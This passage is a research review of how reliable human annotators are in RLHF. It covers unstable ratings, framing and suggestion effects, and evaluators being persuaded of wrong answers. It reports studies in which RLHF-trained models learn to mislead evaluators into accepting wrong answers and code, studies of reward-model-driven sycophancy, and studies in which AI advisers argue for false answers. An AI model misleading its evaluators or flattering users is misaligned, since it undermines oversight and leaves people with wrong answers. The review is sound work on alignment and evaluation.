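Someone choosing a president usually knows each candidate's party and has often voted for one of those parties before. An annotator comparing two AI answers has seldom seen either answer before, may know little about the subject, and has no party label to go by. In these respects, the task is more like answering a survey question about an unfamiliar law. But the annotator can read both answers, and if one is plainly better, they can pick it without having had an opinion beforehand.

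*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: applying the developers' own standards, supplying evidence, and having the authority to decide how a system should behave. Only annotators in the last role resemble voters, and even they may have no settled view of the question.

If annotators lack firm opinions, the survey theories predict that they will contradict themselves when they rate something twice, and that the wording and layout of the task will affect their ratings. Small influences should also matter most when two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a confident tone adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, the share of annotators who choose it over an equally good rival rises from 50% to 62%. If the rival's reward is 3 higher to begin with, the share rises only from about 5% to 8%.

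Some annotation rules also push people to express a preference they may not have. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) quotes guidelines telling annotators to use the tie option "very, very rarely". In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) let annotators call two answers equal, and the annotators did so in 31% of comparisons.

### Rating the same answer twice

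Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets that both used scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored AI systems' replies in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

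These shares probably overstate how often people contradict themselves, because similar prompts can deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same answer to the same prompt, and only 44 of those came from the same AI model. In the other 71, the scores may have differed because the prompts or answers did.

The differences in ratings among the 44 exact repeats are harder to dismiss. One person saw an AI system reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. An accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, got 89 and 15 from the same person.

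The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes and 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to mistakes such as misreading the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They classified all 18 cases about greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This is weak evidence, because they used the type of content to help decide the category. Someone with no view on whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still have firm views on medical advice.

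The 44 cases can't show how common such contradictions are, because the researchers selected them for having a gap of at least 15 points. Estimating a rate would also require the repeats on which people agreed with themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, in which annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and in 19 of 24 for similarity in meaning. Ratings of quality may be less stable, because quality is less concrete than similarity.

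An annotator who changes their answer may still have a preference. Someone who chooses answer A 75% of the time will, if asked twice, give two different answers more than a third of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable, but they object to treating it the same way as a random answer or one that depends on irrelevant wording.

### The same request in different words

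To test the effect of wording, the researchers used seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts. They considered three of the pairs equivalent.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
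| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 71% of the 281 paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person rated one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

On the app question, people's changes largely cancelled out in the average. On the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points, and recruiting more annotators would not remove a shift that many of them share. It is less clear whether this shift was an error. The first wording was about ignoring alarms and the second was about maximizing power output, so some people may reasonably have thought the first was more malicious. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

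In the other four pairs, that researcher judged one request to be more harmful. Only 8% of the paired ratings clearly reversed that order, although many people rated the two requests about the same. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' concession that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They think many RLHF tasks are like this, and are mainly concerned about ambiguous questions and questions of value.

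### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. The finding therefore doesn't prove that unstable answers decide many safety judgments.

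An annotator who considers some privacy requests dangerous and others harmless can score as inconsistent on this measure, even if they would give the same ratings next week. One who rates every request in a theme near 100 will score as very consistent, which may partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

The verdicts came from simulated panels of five annotators, and a request counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when panels included only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they included only the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators changed fewer verdicts than that figure suggests. The choice of annotators can change a majority verdict, but the reversed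 verdicts did not necessarily come from people without opinions, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Annotators who did not notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed them an answer and asked them to explain why they had chosen it as the better one. On four of these pages per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

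Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. The evidence from their written explanations is more mixed.

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Matched the answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the rejected answer on the screen | 21% |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

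In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice while looking at a different answer. They seem to have remembered something about that choice even though they did not object. In another fifth of cases, they defended the answer they had just rejected. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

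Failing to notice a swap suggests that people often remember little about a choice between unfamiliar texts and are not strongly committed to it. It does not show that anyone persuaded them the other answer was better. Participants could no longer see both answers to compare them, and Wu did not ask them to choose again. Some may have noticed and stayed silent, since nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a later questionnaire. Ordinary annotation platforms also often keep both answers visible and don't require a written explanation.

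Earlier experiments that Wu cites used the same trick on moral and political opinions. People noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, as one would expect if they held these opinions more firmly than their views on AI answers. In one experiment, secretly reversing people's political answers also shifted how they intended to vote. Defending a view they never expressed can therefore persuade people, but Wu's experiment does not show whether this happens to annotators.

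### Instructions, layouts and suggestions

Developers can change what people prefer by changing how they ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. A person can judge a route by the points it earned or by the quality of the decisions. These standards can conflict, as when someone wins money with a lottery ticket that was a bad purchase.

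Showing a number for one standard beside each route clearly moved people's choices towards that standard, though nobody told them to use the number. Each group had about 40 people. Training people to apply one of the standards also worked, at least within the same game.

Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which people preferred, produced a small but significant shift, while asking which reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had only nine people each, and routes in a game are much simpler than chatbot answers. But everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the differences came from how people applied them.

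Bansal and colleagues compared two common ways of collecting ratings, scoring each answer separately and choosing between two answers. The methods produced the same result in only 41% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches involved a tie under one method, but the methods produced opposite winners in 14% of comparisons. Some of this may be disagreement between people, because the scores and choices did not necessarily come from the same annotators. Mismatches were more common when the answers were close in quality, as the survey theories predict.

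Screen layout can affect annotators' judgments. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both questions were on one screen, but in 33.8% in one of the versions that split the questions across two screens.

Professional annotators given reworded instructions were steadier. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) hired ten of them to rate 650 items using several versions of the same instructions. On average, ratings were identical 78% of the time. Agreement was 0.71 on one measure and 0.80 on another, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. AI judges were much more sensitive to the same rewordings, averaging about 0.4, so replacing people with them would not solve the problem.

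The largest effect came from suggesting an answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, many of them about COVID-19 vaccines. Without suggestions, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not the researchers disclosed that the suggestions came from AI.

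GPT-4 gave annotators a list of suggested labels, with no argument for them. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and changed what the data appeared to show. Without suggestions, annotators found 4 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 with suggestions. Some of this change may reflect themes that GPT-4 spotted and people had missed, rather than error.

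### Agreement between annotators

Annotators can disagree with each other even when each one's judgment is stable. A Democrat and a Republican, for example, may disagree about a politician for decades without either changing their mind. Low agreement on a question of values may therefore come from firm but opposing opinions, while low agreement on whether a date is correct means that some annotators are wrong.

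Annotators tend to agree more when they apply an explicit standard. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), three of the paper's authors used written criteria to judge whether AI outputs were valid. Their agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 0 means chance. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement among nine people who rated 300 AI responses, with an average correlation of 0.97.

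Agreement is often much lower when people have to interpret a text or weigh several qualities. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined 14 studies in which people classified texts. Average agreement was 0.61 in the more reliable half of the studies and 0.28 in the others. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44% of the time. They directly contradicted each other in 10% of cases, because most disagreements involved a tie.

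Agreement rates for general AI answers are closer to those for research ideas. Bansal and colleagues found 63% agreement between one annotator and the combined verdict of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. These studies used different measures and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable.

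High agreement doesn't always mean annotators' judgments are reliable. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels. They agreed more because they had all seen the same suggestions. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the data more heavily influenced by GPT-4.

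### Whether annotators were just not paying attention

Some of these results could be due to inattention rather than a lack of opinions. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same AI answer, which only repeated the user's question. This suggests that they did not read it carefully one of those times. Many of the vague explanations in Wu's experiment may also have come from people trying to finish quickly. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that researchers caught an annotator using a language model in a pilot, then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted the task into a model.

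Inattention probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent. In their study, annotators gave very different scores to two equivalent questions about Goldman Sachs 5% of the time, and to two equivalent reactor requests 24% of the time. Carelessness should affect both pairs about equally, so something about the reactor requests, whether their wording or the difficulty of judging them, must account for much of the difference. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions greatly changed the labels people chose but did not significantly change how many people failed basic checks of understanding.

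Even if inattention explained most of the instability, annotators would not resemble committed voters, who can ignore a campaign and still vote for their usual party. An annotator who skims two answers has no such default and may pick the one that looks better at a glance.

Better pay and screening could make annotators less careless, but would not give them opinions on subjects they have never considered. Developers could learn more about how stable the judgments are by asking each annotator to rate a few items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would cost about $250.

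### Which ratings resemble a vote

Annotators' judgments are least like settled votes when two answers are close in quality, the subject is unfamiliar, or the standard is a vague word such as "helpful" or "harmful". Annotators then have little basis for sticking with one choice, and a number on the screen or a suggested label can change it. Most of these experiments did not test whether a persuasive answer would have the same effect, but they give little reason to expect annotators to resist one strongly.

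The comparison also fails when one answer is clearly better, because annotators can see its advantages and are likely to choose it each time, even without loyalty. This stability protects them only while they can see the fault in the worse answer. An annotator who cannot spot an error may prefer the same wrong answer every time.

A rating is most like a vote when it depends on a political or moral view the annotator already holds, as when an annotator rates whether an answer treats Donald Trump fairly. But none of these studies systematically tested how stable annotators' ratings are on partisan questions.

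## Evaluators persuaded of wrong answers

An annotator can give the same rating every time and still be wrong, so researchers need questions with known answers to measure how easily someone can talk a person out of a correct answer. Experiments with such questions are closer to the work of judging AI output than studies of votes or opinions are.

### A quiz with good and bad advice

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions or forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with an adviser, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of late 2024. The adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human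 advisers earned money when quiz takers followed their advice. Quiz takers knew that their adviser might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

The researchers then ran a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, replacing the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Adviser | Accuracy without an adviser | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
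|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude's bad advice lowered quiz takers' scores by 15 points, about twice as much as bad advice from a person, and its good advice raised them by 12. Most people already knew the answer, so there were more people to mislead than to correct, which makes falsehood look more persuasive than truth. The persuasion rate adjusts for this. Assuming nobody moved against the advice, Claude's bad advice persuaded about 21% of the people who would have been right, and its good advice persuaded about 41% of those who would have been wrong. The figures for DeepSeek are about 23% and 34%. True answers were therefore more persuasive, as Mercier's account of vigilance predicts, but many people were still misled.

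An adviser as persuasive as Claude would raise people's average accuracy if it were right more than about 55% of the time, assuming people responded to it the same way. Most current AI systems would easily exceed that on trivia, so high average accuracy among the people they advise can hide how persuasive the systems are when they are wrong.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who typed about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that an older model, Llama 3.1, won only 51.2% of its debates against 20 experienced debaters, though those debates had no known right answer. DeepSeek was better than people only at misleading, and that comparison uses results from two experiments.

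Claude's lead over human advisers also shrank by about 1 point per question, from 13 points at the start. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. People seem to have learned to distrust an adviser whose errors they had recognized, and an evaluator who recognizes none of the errors has no such reason for distrust.

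### Approval of wrong answers after RLHF

In the quiz, the researchers told the models to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval could have a similar result without such instructions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without saying which were which.

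In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run the program and write their own tests.

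The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on general ratings of chatbots and the other on ratings of arguments about this kind of question. For programs, they used a simple automatic check that resembled the way students tested them.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
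| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. With task-specific ratings, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

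Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the results and found that the reward models never received the passages. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could earn more reward mainly by sounding right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

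Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the table's three rows, the one with general ratings. They supplied full passages and used a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen's team had told them that it limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack time to check long texts. Chandna's team replies that Wen's paper never mentioned this, and that developers would normally treat such cuts as bugs.

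The critics did not repeat the human study, and their objections do not change what it measured. Evaluators who could consult a passage or run a program accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs. It is still uncertain how often normal training produces such outputs, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence that it can. In that study, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also made misleading language more common.

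### Expertise and access to sources

Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell by about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists (from 79.7% to 19.8%) and by about 37 points among very experienced ones (from 82.3% to 45.5%).

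These radiologists saw only a suggested category, with no argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with written advice. In Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six fictitious cases. They had 75 minutes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than the other group's (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

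If the errors in the AI advice affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The loss would be larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI training, so it can't show whether the training gave any protection.

Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label.

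In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing the sources behind an AI system's answer makes it easier to check. The study involved 46 physicians in dermatology. For each of 16 questions, a physician answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited. The physician judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

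When the physicians were right and the system was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no cited passage supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought one did. Citations helped when the system was right, since physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 77% of the time if a passage seemed to support it and 34% if none did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomize citation quality, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. But access to sources protects evaluators only if they can tell whether a passage proves the point or is just relevant to it.

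Experts can also be too resistant to AI advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access had passed up a lot of good advice. But in a 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after forming their own.

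The evidence on experts is thin. The medical experiments were small and used written cases or stored images, and Chanda and colleagues' results on resisting wrong advice come from 48 decisions. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, and their programmers were students. None of these experiments compared short and long time limits. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check. Extra time might therefore help those who know what to check.

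### Hearing the other side

A developer could also protect evaluators by having a second AI system argue against the first. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues compared this kind of debate with advice from a single system in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream science on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The single system argued for the right verdict about half the time.

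The table shows how often people with a single adviser ended up with the right verdict.

| First verdict | Adviser argued for the right verdict | Adviser argued for the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Wrong | 74.7% | 18.9% |

Some people changed their minds even when the adviser agreed with them, so the effect of the adviser is the difference across each row. A wrong adviser lowered accuracy by about 40 points among people who had started right. A right adviser raised it by about 56 points among people who had started wrong, so right advisers again had the larger effect. Over all sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two opposing advisers.

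*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technical subjects. The experiments had 507 participants and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50%.

Debate offers modest protection against being persuaded of wrong answers. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject, which helps explain why accuracy started below 50%. A debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%, so up to half of the gain might not reflect better judgment. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but otherwise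 it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges added nothing. Like averaging, voting can't correct an error that most judges share.

Annotators who compare two answers get less help than these judges did, because usually neither answer points out the other's mistakes.

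### Why people defend votes better than answers

Claude's bad advice moved quiz answers by 15 points, while Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved American voting intentions by only 1 or 2. Scarce attention and forgetting cannot explain the gap, because people in both experiments had agreed to the conversations and the effects were measured immediately. However, the two experiments used different models and participants.

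Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference, since many quiz takers were guessing and few voters were. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern within one experiment. With a single adviser, people who started with the right verdict gave it up 40.7% of the time if they had little confidence in it and 26.7% of the time if they were among the most confident. With opposing advisers, the figures were 11.8% and 13.1%, so hearing the other side helped unsure people most.

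People who don't know an answer can protect themselves by checking it. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, so their quiz takers had only their memory and the adviser's argument. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a passage to consult, but three minutes was too short to read it carefully. The programmers could run the code and accepted fewer wrong outputs, but they were different people doing a different task, so checking may not explain the difference. Voters can't look up the right vote either, but they have loyalties and prior knowledge to draw on, while an evaluator who lacks these has to rely on checking.

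Stakes are the least understood of these limits. Liu and colleagues point out that changing a quiz answer has few social consequences, while a committed partisan who switches sides may have to explain it to friends and family. Money gave people some reason to be careful in both the quiz and Wen and colleagues' experiment, but many still accepted wrong answers. Neither experiment varied the payment, so they do not show how much a larger reward would help. It might lead evaluators to check more carefully, but that would help little if they could not recognize the error when they saw it.

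## How a small rating bias can grow in training

Most influences on an annotator's choice are probably weaker than the bad advice in the quiz experiments. A confident tone, for example, might give an answer only a few extra points. On the third view of small persuasion effects, even a few points matter, because training on many ratings can enlarge them. If so, a low limit on how much one answer can sway one annotator would give little protection.

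### Random error and shared bias

Suppose annotators make 10,000 comparisons between a confident answer and an equally good cautious one. If tone made no difference, the confident answers would win about half the time, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If they win 52% of the time, that is four standard errors above an even split, and a reward model can learn the preference. With only 100 comparisons, the standard error would be 5 points, and a 52% win rate would be indistinguishable from chance. Collecting more ratings therefore reduces random error but makes a bias that annotators share easier to learn.

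The bias can come from only some of the annotators. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators whose preferences change under stressful working conditions. If 20% of ratings come from annotators in that state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, that kind of answer is chosen 3 points more often overall. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 50% to 53% creates a reward gap of about 0.12.

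Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200 might provide only as much information as 48 independent ones, if ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Grouping makes the lean harder to measure but does not reduce it. All these numbers are illustrations, since nobody has directly measured how strongly annotators' ratings are correlated within groups.

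### How training multiplies a small lean

If raters prefer the more confident of two equally good answers 55% of the time, confident answers receive a reward 0.2 higher. The last step of RLHF balances reward against distance from the original model. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β is the optimization pressure, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If confident and cautious answers otherwise score alike, this multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.2 × β).

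Suppose the original model sounds confident 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). At β = 10, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, to 1.85, and the model sounds confident 65% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and the model sounds confident 23% of the time.

| Optimization pressure (β) | Share of confident answers if confidence wins 52% | Share if confidence wins 55% |
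|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 23% |
| 4 | 26% | 36% |
| 10 | 36% | 65% |
| 20 | 55% | 93% |

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a setting equivalent to a β of about 93, so a β of 10 is not extreme for published research. But the formula overstates the effect in practice. When the researchers changed a reward model to score headers and lists more highly, a small language model used more of them, but the increase levelled off at about half of what the formula predicted.

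Training in this example changes how often the model sounds confident, but not how strongly confidence affects each annotator. A confident answer still wins only 55% of comparisons with an equally good rival. This ceiling gives some protection, since a clearly better cautious answer still wins most comparisons. But if annotators can't tell which answer is better, they choose based on tone.

### When quality still dominates

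A simple model shows how much depends on whether annotators can see quality. Suppose

reward = a × quality + b × persuasiveness

where a is how strongly ratings respond to real quality and b is how strongly they respond to persuasiveness. Suppose also that quality and persuasiveness are independent across the original model's answers and follow normal distributions with equal variance. Selecting answers with a high reward then improves quality and persuasiveness in the ratio a to b.

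The table shows the expected result of taking the highest-scoring of 16 answers when b = 0.2, with gains in standard deviations.

| How well ratings track quality | Gain in quality | Gain in persuasiveness | Share of the reward increase that comes from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well (a = 1) | 1.73 | 0.35 | 96% |
| Barely (a = 0.1) | 0.79 | 1.58 | 20% |

Annotators are equally open to persuasion in both rows. Quality improves five times as much as persuasiveness in the first row, but only half as much in the second. A developer who knew only that persuasion had a small effect on ratings could not tell which row applied. Short answers that annotators can check against a source probably resemble the first row. Long answers on unfamiliar subjects may resemble the second, and so may answers judged in a hurry, as in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task.

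Quality rises in both rows, so training does not make answers worse in this model. It could do so if the most persuasive answers also tended to be the worst. When a = 0.1, selection lowers quality if the correlation between quality and persuasiveness is below −0.5, but when a = 1, no correlation is negative enough to lower quality.

### Which behaviours training amplifies

The confident-tone example assumed that confident and cautious answers score alike in every other way. Shapira and colleagues proved a result that does not need this assumption. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, such as whether it sounds confident. For a given request, training changes the average of g by

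Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

where the covariance and the average both run over the original model's answers. A feature becomes more common exactly when it tends to appear in the answers to which training gives the most weight. In the example with β = 10, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1), or 1.02, and the average weight is 2.28. The increase is therefore 0.45, which takes the share of confident answers from 20% to 65%.

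Under weak pressure, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, reward), so a feature spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average and even reverse the direction of the change. A similar theorem covers sampling several answers and keeping the best. Both theorems imply that training has little to amplify if the original model almost never shows a behaviour. At β = 10, a style that starts at 0.1% of answers reaches only 0.7%.

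Another of their theorems shows how the reward gap arises from annotators' choices. The reward model learns whether annotators favour a feature from comparisons between answers that have it and answers that lack it. The result depends on the average log-odds of annotators choosing the answer with the feature, not on how often they choose it. Suppose annotators prefer the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time in nine-tenths of such pairs, but only 5% of the time in the rest, where agreeing is obviously foolish. The average log-odds are then about −0.11, so the reward model scores agreement lower overall. A strong preference against agreement in the worst cases can therefore outweigh a mild preference for it in all the others.

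These theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, but the covariance rule has also predicted the results of real training well. Before 54 training runs, Wang and colleagues used it to forecast how changes to a reward model would affect features such as answer length and the use of headers. They correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent, and explained 82% of the response in formatting and length. These results exclude two versions of the reward model that made many answers run to the maximum length. The test used small models and short training runs.

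### Agreement and persuasion

Shapira and colleagues mainly studied sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

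They then sampled answers from a model without telling it whether to agree, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Sampling more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

Sycophantic answers affirm beliefs that people already hold, while persuasive answers change them, so an annotator who favours agreeable answers has not necessarily been persuaded of anything. The same mathematics applies to both because g can stand for any feature of an answer, including a confident tone, a long list of claims or the omission of a side effect. Training amplifies the feature if it goes with higher reward. The 30% to 40% figure applies only to agreement and does not show how often reward models favour persuasive wrong answers.

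### What random errors do to a reward model

Random rating errors can weaken the link between reward and quality, though they don't tilt the reward in one direction. Wu tested this with a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons between AI answers, swapping the labels on a random share of them before training reward models. For a small reward model, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%.

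The damage barely showed in the usual measure of quality, the share of test comparisons a model predicts correctly. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered that share by only 0.9 points for the small model. A reward model can still order most pairs correctly when the score gaps within them have become much smaller.

Errors did more harm on close comparisons. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the small model reversed 40% of its original preferences, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23% of them. Annotators' ratings are also least stable on close comparisons, so real errors may do more damage than one would expect from their overall number.

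The correlation between an answer's length and its reward grew as labels became noisier, rising from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong. Random swaps should weaken a preference for length as well as one for quality, so length may be easier to learn from poor data. In the formula, random errors can lower *a* more than *b*, which gives a small bias more influence even though annotators are no easier to persuade.

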